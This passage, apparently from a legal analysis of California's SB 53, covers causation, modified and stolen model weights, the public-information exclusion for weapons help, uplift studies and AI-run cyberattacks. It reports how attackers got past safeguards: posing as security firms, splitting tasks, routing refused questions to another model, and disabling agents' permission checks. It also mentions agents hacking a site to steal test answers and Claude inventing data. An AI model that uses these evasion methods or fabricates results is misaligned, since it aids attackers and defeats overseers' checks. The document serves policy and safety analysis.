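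It is less clear how many people can stand between the model and the harm. Suppose a model gives a chemist detailed help with a nerve agent. The chemist writes a manual, and two years later a stranger follows it and kills 80 people. The delay alone shouldn't matter. CACI 430 excludes "remote" factors, but its notes quote a 2019 asbestos decision, *Lopez v. The Hillshire Brands Co.*, in which the court warned that the word could mislead jurors into thinking it refers to time. How much of the model's help remains in the manual matters more. The contribution is probably material if the stranger follows the model's synthesis route, but it may be trivial if the chemist replaced that route with a better one and kept only the model's advice on ventilation. A natural measure is uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with the model than with the other resources available to them.

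For cyberattacks and the listed crimes, the separate condition about human oversight can take a risk outside the definition whatever the model contributed.

### Modified copies and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, anyone can fine-tune a copy by training it further. SB 1047 defined terms for such copies. In the June 2024 draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, a "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy and one fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Above that figure, the result was a new covered model, and the person who fine-tuned it became its developer. SB 53 has no such terms, so whether the original developer is responsible for a modified copy depends on the general definition.

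That definition probably covers many modified copies. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying", so publishing weights is deployment. The main clause uses "a frontier model" twice, once for the developer's work and once for the incident, and doesn't require the two to be the same model. A lightly fine-tuned copy is also most likely a frontier model itself, because the compute from the original training run counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

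Whoever modified the copy will often have no duties under SB 53. To count as a frontier developer, a group must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and a group that uses 10^22 operations for fine-tuning has used a ten-thousandth of that. A court might add the original training run to the group's total, but the more natural reading is that the group's own compute must reach the threshold. If so, only the original developer has to assess the risk.

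Whether the original developer's work contributes materially depends on what the modification changed. If someone removes a model's refusals and the copy then explains how to make a pathogen, the original already contained that knowledge. The contribution is plain on all three readings, and people strip safeguards from published weights often enough to make it foreseeable. If a laboratory instead trains the copy on secret virology data that the original never saw, the dangerous knowledge comes from the laboratory, but the original still supplies the general ability to reason about the data. That contribution is probably material if the laboratory couldn't have managed without it, and doubtful if the laboratory could have trained a small specialist model from scratch instead.

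In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability. If the small model's own training uses fewer than 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model. The risk of an attack by the small model alone then falls outside the main definition, however much the large model contributed. Only the whistleblower rules, which refer to foundation models, would cover it.

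A developer whose weights are stolen is a victim of the theft, but the word "storage" in the definition would have little purpose if the theft ended the developer's contribution. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. Because the definition doesn't depend on fault, good security doesn't remove the contribution, but it lowers the probability of theft and so may make the risk immaterial. If a thief used a stolen model in an attack, a company that kept its weights behind weak passwords would contribute as much as one whose weights only a foreign intelligence service could reach, but perhaps only the first would have a material risk to report.

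The contribution can also shrink as other models improve. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights in 2026 and uses them in an attack in 2029, when better models are free to download. The developer's storage of the weights probably no longer contributes under the but-for test, since the thief could have done the same with a free model. It still does under the more-than-trivial reading, because the thief used the stolen model. Before a theft, a company can only guess how long its weights would stay valuable, so it would be rash to dismiss the risk on the ground that competitors will catch up.

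## Publicly accessible information and help with CBRN weapons

A model can contribute materially to a weapons attack and still pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53, if it contributed only information that people could already get elsewhere. The public-information exclusion removes the risk from what a frontier model tells people if the same material is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the public source isn't itself a foundation model. The exclusion can apply to published code for breaking into computers, but it matters most for expert-level assistance with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, because a model gives most of that assistance in words. SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance" or any of the exclusion's key phrases.

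### The exclusion phrase by phrase

"Information" includes answers to questions, lists of references, diagrams and computer files. The exclusion doesn't cover the risk from an AI agent's actions, such as placing an order with a supplier or running a laboratory robot, even if the agent follows publicly accessible instructions.

Advice over a long conversation is harder to classify. A developer would argue that each message is information. A lawyer for the state could reply that the Legislature used a different word, "assistance", for the listed conduct, so the exclusion covers risk from the facts in the conversation but not risk from the coaching. That reply has some force, but coaching also consists of information, so a court would more likely decide the case on the exclusion's later words about the form of the information.

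Information is "publicly accessible" if people can get it, even if few have tried. A paywalled journal paper probably qualifies, because anyone can buy it, like a textbook. A report that survives in a single archive probably qualifies too, if the archive admits the public. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person, so a developer can argue that cost and obscurity make no difference. The state could answer that courts must construe the law liberally, and that a document is hardly public if only a specialist would know to ask for it. A database that admits only vetted researchers is not publicly accessible under either argument.

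Leaked files are harder to classify. The exclusion doesn't require lawful publication, so a secret report that has sat on an open website for years is probably publicly accessible. A file that was online for one afternoon probably isn't, because the statute uses the present tense and the file may no longer be accessible.

The present tense also weakens an argument developers may favor, that a model trained on public text can output only public information, because some of that text may no longer be public. Developers can also train on private data, and a model can draw conclusions that no document contains.

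Because of the final phrase, "a source other than a foundation model", a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that another model gives out the same information. Companies do compare their models this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, assesses the marginal risk of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, against another company's model, Kimi K3. Beam is probably below SB 53's compute threshold, so the law likely doesn't apply to it, but a frontier developer couldn't use the same comparison to claim the exclusion. If two frontier models give out the same unpublished method, both developers have a risk to assess, although the rival model might still matter to causation.

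If someone posts a model's answer on a website, then on a literal reading the answer becomes publicly accessible that day, because the website isn't a foundation model. The exclusion would then apply to the model because of its own output. The word "otherwise" counts against this reading, since it suggests access that doesn't depend on the model. But as more of the web consists of AI-written text, developers will often be unable to tell whether a page has a human source.

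The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to favor toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. A system that only designs molecules is probably not general enough to be a foundation model. If such a system were open to everyone, a chatbot that named the same molecules might fall under the exclusion for information available from a source other than a foundation model, even though AI had produced the information both times.

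### What makes assistance "expert-level"

"Expert-level assistance" could describe the quality of the help or its effect on the recipient. A model meets the first reading if its advice is as good as an expert's, but it meets the second only if the recipient ends up able to do what an expert can do.

Models met the first standard early in some areas. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The second standard is much harder to meet, because a person with excellent advice may still lack the manual skill, equipment or patience to follow it.

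The grammar supports the first reading, since "expert-level" modifies "assistance" and not the user. The effect on the user still matters under a different part of the definition, because advice that nobody can carry out will rarely contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A basic fact from a school textbook isn't expert-level help, so it falls outside the definition even without the exclusion. The exclusion makes a difference for material that is both expert and public, such as specialist papers, technical manuals and published histories of old weapons programs. How much it removes depends on how loosely a court reads "form". Much expert knowledge about old weapons is public in fragments. If a court decides that fragments are a similar form of the whole, the exclusion could remove much of the weapons assistance that the definition would otherwise cover.

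### Whether combining public facts creates a new form

The best evidence of what legislators had in mind is the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which "can synthesize that information and guide a user" in making a pathogen that nobody has seen before. The facts are public, and the danger comes from what the model does with them. If a developer treated every answer built from public facts as public, it would come close to excluding the committee's own example from catastrophic risk.

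The comparison isn't conclusive, because it dates from July, before the bill had any exclusions. And a previously unknown pathogen is new in substance as well as form, so a developer could argue that the example doesn't apply to help with a known weapon.

A developer would also point to the word "similar". Chatbots rarely repeat a source word for word, so the exclusion would apply to almost nothing if every rearrangement counted as a new form. Courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. Textbooks and review articles also combine earlier work, and a person with enough time can combine web pages without AI.

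The state also has a textual argument. The Legislature could have excluded all "publicly accessible" information, but it added a condition about form. Public information can therefore fall outside the exclusion if it is public only in some other form. The obvious example is facts scattered across fifty papers. Someone has to work out which papers matter, which contradict each other and which are wrong, and that used to require an expert.

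One test that respects both arguments is whether the user would be about as well off with the public source as with the model's answer. The statute doesn't contain this test, and a court might prefer another, but this one gives sensible results. A paraphrase or short summary has a substantially similar form. A translation probably does too, because people could hire a translator. A synthesis of many papers has a new form if choosing and reconciling them took expertise.

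Tailoring is a matter of degree. Any reader could convert metric units to imperial ones, but adapting a method to the equipment one user owns takes judgment. Correcting a user's mistake is the clearest case of a new form, because a published source can list common errors but can't identify the one this user has just made.

It is also unclear how much of the output to compare with public sources. The individual sentences of almost any dangerous answer are public, but the whole answer may not exist anywhere else. The reference to "form" favors comparing the whole, since a single sentence has little form of its own, and related answers should probably count together. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes people developing conventional weapons who split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the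 full purpose. If developers could assess each session separately, a user could bring a covered risk within the exclusion just by opening new conversations.

### How researchers measure uplift

Whether a model adds anything to public sources is partly a factual question, which researchers study by measuring uplift. They give two groups the same task, let one group use a model, and compare the results. Ideally they assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups don't differ in skill. The result depends heavily on who takes part, what the comparison group may use, and what the researchers score, since it is much easier to get a correct answer on a screen than a working result in a laboratory.

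In the best recent studies, the comparison group could use the internet but no language model. This is close to the exclusion's baseline of public sources other than foundation models. The two differ because participants had only a few hours or weeks to search, and a document can be publicly accessible even if none of them finds it.

Earlier evidence was weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on an MIT classroom exercise in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. As the committee described it, the exercise had no comparison group, so it showed what chatbots would tell people but not how much more they helped than a search engine. The laboratory studies that followed had ten or fewer participants.

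Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, using harmless tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of people working at computers.

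| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a science or engineering background |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet, with language models blocked | Internet, with no language models or AI search summaries |
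| Model group | Internet plus leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers | Internet plus several leading models of 2025, with safeguards |
| Main outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of biology questions and problems |
| Result | 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%), 5 of 76 without (6.6%) | Just over 17% with models, about 5% without |

The laboratory trial has the stronger design of the two. Hong and colleagues preregistered their plan, randomly assigned all participants, and had assessors judge the results without knowing who had used a model. The difference in the main outcome was well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759).

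Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

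Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which matters for the exclusion because YouTube videos are public. A video may be better than a chatbot for skills that people learn by watching someone's hands. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

The gain was large on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison favors the novices. Only ten people completed the written and multiple-choice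 tasks, which made up most of the eight sets, and they alternated between working with and without models.

Models made no measurable difference on one set of problems, where the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. People without models scored 0.582 on average, and people with models scored 0.534. The researchers suspect that models didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. The evidence is imperfect, because some models refused to help and participants accidentally received an incomplete prompt. But if the researchers are right, models help novices partly by leading them to the right document. SB 53 excludes the risk from a model repeating that document as long as it is public, even if the novice would never have found it alone.

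The same study supports treating error correction as more than access to facts. Zhang and colleagues estimated that model access raised the share of responses with a major error correction by 37 percentage points, but made no significant difference to independent explanation or research. They concluded that correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the interval around the estimate is very wide, from about 6 to 67 points, and an AI system classified the responses.

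Neither study tested users with basic university training in biology. These users may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Both studies also used models from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how much the stronger models of late 2026 can help a novice.

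An uplift study alone can't show whether the exclusion applies, because it measures a model's average effect on people's performance, while the exclusion concerns particular information. A model can raise novices' scores by finding public papers for them, and the risk from the information in those papers is still excluded. If a model reveals an unpublished method to novices who fail to use it, the study would find no uplift, but the exclusion wouldn't apply to that method.

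### What system cards conclude about biology

Developers publish their own conclusions in system cards, which report tests of a new model, and SB 53 lets them put their transparency reports there. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making a novel one.

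By these standards, several 2026 models have crossed the lower threshold and none has clearly crossed the higher one. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 placed that model between the same two thresholds. Anthropic again found only CB-1 capabilities in the later Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". By contrast, it thought that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, could give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

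Developers may also apply strong safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. OpenAI did this in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

"Expert-level assistance" in SB 53 is not equivalent to CB-2. The law covers help with "a" biological weapon, whether known or novel, and the help must be at an expert's level, but the model need not make experts unnecessary. A CB-1 finding is therefore good evidence that a model can engage in the listed conduct. It doesn't establish a catastrophic risk, because the harm must still be foreseeable and large enough, and safeguards may make the remaining risk immaterial. It also doesn't show whether the information is public.

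Anthropic's post about the biology safeguards on Fable 5, its general-access model, says the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, a developer could hardly use the exclusion for publicly accessible information to dismiss all of the biological risk from such a model. But the exclusion applies to information, and Anthropic refers to "capabilities" without identifying any particular information.

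Safeguards don't follow the exclusion for publicly accessible information either. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the user over to an older model. A filter triggered by topic will stop many textbook answers along with the dangerous ones. SB 53 allows this because the exclusion doesn't restrict what a model may refuse.

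### The biological misuse cases of 2026

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026. The order refers to "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" but does not name a company or case. The most likely basis is Anthropic's misuse report, published eight days earlier, which included five biological cases.

If so, the order overstates what the report established. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. It said their research could support weapons development but might also have medical or defensive uses. Ortutay (2026) described it in the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* as "research that could have led to biological weapons". The word "individuals" is also imprecise, because several of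 the projects had links to states. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, emphasized those links when he spoke of "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

In the first case, a safety filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse.

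A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of a covert reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed the request because the project explicitly aimed to weaken the virus.

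The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalog of venom components and a system for optimizing them, with new painkillers among the stated goals. Another redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. The filters mostly allowed this work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to restrict research on new compounds.

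The public-information exclusion would settle few of these cases. The clerical help with bird flu probably wasn't expert-level, so the exclusion isn't needed there. The platform's switch to a competitor shows why the exclusion doesn't count other models as public sources. If it did, one permissive model could exempt all the others. The exclusion doesn't cover newly designed toxins because information about them isn't public yet.

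The grant application that Opus 5 drafted comes closest to a real dispute. Much of its background was presumably in published papers, but Anthropic reported that the model also supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and plans in case something failed. That combination was probably new, but it is far more doubtful that it was help in creating a "weapon", because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus.

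Even so, a case can be evidence of a catastrophic risk without being an example of the listed conduct, because the definition concerns what might happen. If a model can draft a research plan for scientists with legitimate aims, its developer has to consider who else might ask for one. Anthropic did not read the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. The order calls for advice on several changes to state law, but none of the listed changes would alter the exclusion.

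### A textbook fact, an overview and a troubleshooting session

Suppose a student asks a frontier model how a certain toxin affects the body, and the model gives the explanation found in standard medical textbooks. The exclusion applies even though the wording is different, because anyone could find the same explanation in a library. Even without the exclusion, the risk would fall outside the definition, because the answer isn't expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon.

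A second user asks for an overview of how past weapons programs overcame their main technical obstacles. The model draws on sixty publications, ranks the obstacles, discards claims that later work disproved and produces forty pages. If a published review already covers the same material in similar detail, the overview is substantially similar and the risk is excluded. If the sixty publications are the only public sources, the better reading is that the overview has a new form, because the user couldn't have replaced it with any one of them. The case is harder if a published review exists but is twenty years old and leaves two of the obstacles unsolved. The exclusion then probably covers only the risk from the parts of the overview that match the review.

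The overview must also be expert-level assistance, which doesn't depend on its length. A forty-page history that doesn't help anyone build a weapon is outside the listed conduct, even if no one has written it before. The ranking and the discarding of false claims bring the overview closer to an expert's advice.

A third user has tried to make a weapon and failed. The user describes what happened and sends a photograph, and the model identifies the likely mistake and suggests a change. The user tries again, reports back and gets another correction. Every general principle behind the advice may already be published, but the diagnosis isn't, because nobody else has seen this user's failed attempt.

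An answer that someone in an online forum might give if asked is not yet accessible to anybody, though a developer might object that people have always been able to ask for help there. Hong and colleagues drew a similar line in the laboratory trial by letting participants read forums but not post in them. If a forum already contains a reply to someone with the identical problem, the exclusion may cover that piece of advice, but it wouldn't cover the risk from the whole session, in which the model keeps responding to new results. Of the three users, this one poses the risk that most clearly stays within the definition, provided that the advice counts as expert-level and the weapon could cause enough harm.

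### Checking what is public without publishing a guide

A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion has to find a public source for each dangerous answer and compare the two. A thorough search produces a file that matches every dangerous question with the best public source for its answer. That file would be more useful to an attacker than most of the documents it cites, because the developer would already have done the searching and sorting that a novice finds difficult.

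SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish such a file. A large developer need only publish summaries, and it may redact what is necessary to protect public safety. If it does, it must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the safety concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. So the public may learn that a company excluded certain risks because the information was already available, but not what the information was or where it was available. Readers can't check the claim without repeating the dangerous search. An outside assessor with access to the file could check it, but the law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

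Whether information is public can also change after the developer has checked. An archive may close, a website may remove a leaked file, or a new paper may publish a method that was secret. A model can also phrase the same advice in many ways, so a developer can compare only a sample of its outputs with public sources. The developer may find it easier to give up the exclusion and assess all expert-level weapons assistance together, whether or not parts of it are public. SB 53 does not prevent this, and the developer would then not need to compile the file.

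## Cyberattacks: human oversight, property damage and share prices

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition that doesn't apply to help with CBRN weapons. An attack that people direct is therefore probably outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it kills. Although the condition is part of the listed conduct and not one of the exclusions, it may keep more cyber risk out of the law than the exclusions do.

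The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's reason for covering cyberattacks only partly fits the human-oversight condition. The committee wrote that a large attack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and also find weaknesses on its own. It argued that because models can work with "minimal or no human prompting", they could commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not. The condition fits the concern about models that work alone but leaves out most of the concern about malicious code, because a person who takes code from a model and runs it is directing the attack.

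The Legislature could have covered only expert-level help with cyberattacks that people direct, as it did for weapons. One argument for leaving out all such help is that programmers ask models for code all day, and the same knowledge of a flaw lets one person repair it and another exploit it. But much biological knowledge can also be used well or badly. Marginal risk doesn't explain the difference either, because a model can add a great deal to an attack that a person directs. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, though people still set the targets.

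### What counts as a cyberattack

SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". The word ordinarily covers breaking into a computer system, disabling it, or destroying or stealing what is on it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 isn't limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, so an attack on a hotel chain can count if it does enough damage.

Some specialists reserve "attack" for operations that disrupt or destroy, and call the theft of information espionage. A developer could therefore argue that a model that only copies files isn't carrying out a cyberattack. A court would probably reject the argument, because everyday usage is broader and the law directs courts to construe it liberally. The dispute will rarely matter, since copying files seldom injures anyone or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

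A cyberattack doesn't have to be a crime to count under the definition. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), summarizes this part of the definition as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". "Autonomous" is a fair short version of the oversight condition, but "criminal" adds a requirement. The test of whether a human would have committed a crime applies only to murder, assault, extortion and theft, so for a cyberattack, a court doesn't have to decide what a human in the model's place would have intended.

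An accident is probably not an attack. If a company asks an AI agent to free up disk space and the agent erases the records of a thousand clinics, nobody has attacked the clinics in the usual sense. The deletion might still count as evading control if the agent got around limits its user had set.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known test of the oversight condition. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

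Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, too many for anyone to follow. The operators got Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided which data to take and keep. Their reviews were short, though. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching and copying a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

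Anthropic wrote that people served in "strategic supervisory roles", but also that Claude worked "with minimal human oversight", so its wording doesn't establish whether the people's role counts as oversight under SB 53. Anthropic wasn't interpreting the law, which had not yet taken effect.

The campaign is useful only for testing this one condition. Anthropic reported stolen data but no deaths, injuries or large-scale destruction, so nothing suggests the harm came near the threshold. None of the exclusions would have changed the result. The sponsor was a foreign government, not the U.S. federal government, and Claude's contribution was clearly material, although the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools.

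### Whether an attacker's supervision is "meaningful"

A developer would argue that the operators' supervision was meaningful in the ordinary sense. They read Claude's findings, decided whether it could continue and could have stopped it at any of those points. They also had to check its work carefully, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. The statute refers to "human" oversight without requiring that the human be well-intentioned or work for the developer. The Legislature did specify whose control mattered when it listed evading the control of the model's "frontier developer or user", and even there a user can be a criminal.

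The drafting history also helps the developer. The July text covered extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies that a model committed "with limited human intervention", according to Bennett's (2025) *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. People who do 10 to 20 percent of the work arguably provide only limited intervention, so a crime run like the espionage campaign could have met that wording. The Legislature replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", which is harder to satisfy, and also applied the new condition to cyberattacks.

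A lawyer for the state would reply that "meaningful" must exclude some human involvement, and that a few minutes' review of several hours' work may be a formality. Between approvals, Claude tested passwords, moved through networks and sorted stolen data without a person guiding each step. A court could treat each period between approvals as separate conduct and find that nobody supervised it.

The state could also cite another 2025 California bill, on AI systems in critical infrastructure, although SB 53 doesn't adopt that bill's standard for human oversight. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill called for a person to monitor such a system in real time and approve its plans and actions before it carried them out. The espionage group fell short of that standard because it approved only the major steps and couldn't have watched every request, but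 supervision can be meaningful without meeting it.

The state could argue more boldly that oversight means restraint, so a criminal who urges a model on isn't overseeing it. But almost everyone who directs a cyberattack on this scale means to do harm. If a wrongdoer's supervision never counted, the condition would exclude almost nothing, and the Legislature could simply have written "a cyberattack".

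One workable test is whether a person understood what the model was about to do and could have stopped it before the harmful step. The statute doesn't contain this test, but it is a sensible reading of "meaningful." Someone who approves five hundred actions an hour without reading them would fail it. The espionage group probably passes, because a person reviewed Claude's findings before the break-in and again before the group took the data. The campaign therefore more likely than not falls outside the listed conduct.

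That conclusion is of limited help to a developer, because SB 53 covers what could happen as well as what did. The operators chose to approve each major step, but if a model can work without those approvals, the next attacker can skip them, and a developer that has read about the campaign can foresee this. In 2025, a developer could have answered that attackers still needed to supervise the model, since Anthropic considered Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Cases from 2026 make that answer much weaker.

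### Attacks with less supervision in 2026

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. The agent broke into one server, moved on to its real target, a database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent worked out the cause and had a fix running 31 seconds later. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying.

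Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that before the attack, someone had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Those steps are probably not meaningful supervision of the attack itself. If choosing the victim were enough, the condition would cover little except attacks that nobody asked for, such as the one Mission Local reported, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The separate item on evading control already covers many such attacks.

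The ransomware case therefore fits the listed conduct better than the espionage campaign does, though some of the facts are uncertain. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or configuration. It inferred the lack of human involvement from the speed of the corrections, the style of the code and the more than 600 actions taken in a short time. The attack hit a single database server, and there is no sign of a loss near $1 billion.

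Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could see more of another attacker's activity because the attacker's agent had accidentally exposed the attacker's files to the internet. On May 7, 2026, the attacker gave a task to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent searched for vulnerable software and gave up on one product after its attempts failed. It then tried a more widely used product, but failed again because the targets required a login.

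*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a warning to Texas institutions from the security center UT Austin RSOC, says the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42 wrote more cautiously that it couldn't recover any operator input after the first task, so there may have been later input that the logs didn't preserve.

The same attacker also worked by hand, and that work caused all the confirmed harm. The attacker stole data from three organizations and ran unauthorized commands on 11 other systems. So only the part of the campaign that failed would meet the oversight condition. Neither part was a catastrophic risk under SB 53, since the harm was far too small and the DeepSeek model may well have been below the compute threshold.

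Unit 42 also found that this attacker had configured four AI coding tools to remove their permission checks. Many coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command, and their developers might argue that this is built-in human oversight. The finding weakens that defense, because if users can turn the prompts off, developers have to foresee that attackers will do so.

Some cases fall in between. Anthropic's September 2026 report described criminals who broke into a software provider and reached the data of roughly 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic observed that such operators often give the AI a general goal without understanding the victim's systems. They can stop the agent at any time but may not know when they should. Under the test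 above, this supervision is weak and may not be meaningful.

### What counts toward $1 billion

Most cyberattacks damage property rather than injure people, so they would usually have to meet the $1 billion threshold. Wrecked machines clearly count. Destroyed data very probably counts too, at least at the cost of restoring or recreating it, because the definition of property in AGORA's copy of the act includes intangible property. Stolen money and ransom payments should also count. The property can belong to anyone, and the definition doesn't require it to be in California.

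Copied data is harder to classify, because the owner still has the original. The theft of a customer list may cause embarrassment without any loss of property, but much of a trade secret's value depends on other people not having it. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a group linked to Russia stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, so the owner no longer controlled who could study it. A court might call that loss of control damage to intangible property, but it would struggle to value it in dollars.

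Whether lost business counts as property damage is also arguable. If an attack closes a carmaker's factories for a month, the missed sales may cost more than the repairs. The state could argue that losing the use of a factory is a loss of property. It could add that the Legislature wouldn't have needed the equity rule, which excludes falls in share value, unless it expected economic losses to count in general. A developer would answer that the Legislature needed that rule only because shares are property, and that lost profits aren't property in the first place.

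The change from "rights in money or property" in the July text to "property" slightly favors the developer, because the older phrase was broader. The committee's September analysis still used the older phrase in one passage, but this is probably a leftover from July, because the same analysis gives the final wording in its summary of the bill. Whether lost business counts remains unsettled, so a careful developer would estimate the damage both with and without it.

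The equity rule is clearer. It excludes only falls in the value of shares and other ownership of a company, so if a model steals shares from people's brokerage accounts, the theft still counts. The rule also doesn't exclude falls in the price of bonds, which are debt, or of most cryptocurrencies, which give no ownership of a company. However, it is doubtful whether a lower price alone counts as "damage".

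The rule sensibly avoids counting some losses twice. Investors mark a company down partly because it will have to pay for repairs, so the repair bill already covers part of the fall in market value. Fear can also push share prices down, and they can recover within days. But the rule ignores any part of the fall that reflects lasting harm, such as customers who never return.

In a hypothetical attack, a model working without supervision destroys $600 million worth of a shipping company's systems and data. The company's market value falls by $900 million, and it loses $450 million in sales while it rebuilds.

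| Loss | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed systems and data | $600 million | Yes for the systems, very probably for the data |
| Fall in market value | $900 million | No, because of the equity rule |
| Lost sales | $450 million | Uncertain |

The destroyed property and the fall in market value total $1.5 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold. But the equity rule excludes the fall in market value, so only the $600 million in destroyed property counts, and the attack falls $400 million short. If a court also counted the lost sales, the total would be $1.05 billion and the attack would qualify.

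A developer assessing its model before any attack can't rely on a single estimate of the damage. If its best estimate is $600 million but it sees a one in ten chance that the same attack would destroy $2 billion worth of property, the risk of the larger loss can still count as catastrophic.

### Public exploit code and agents that use it

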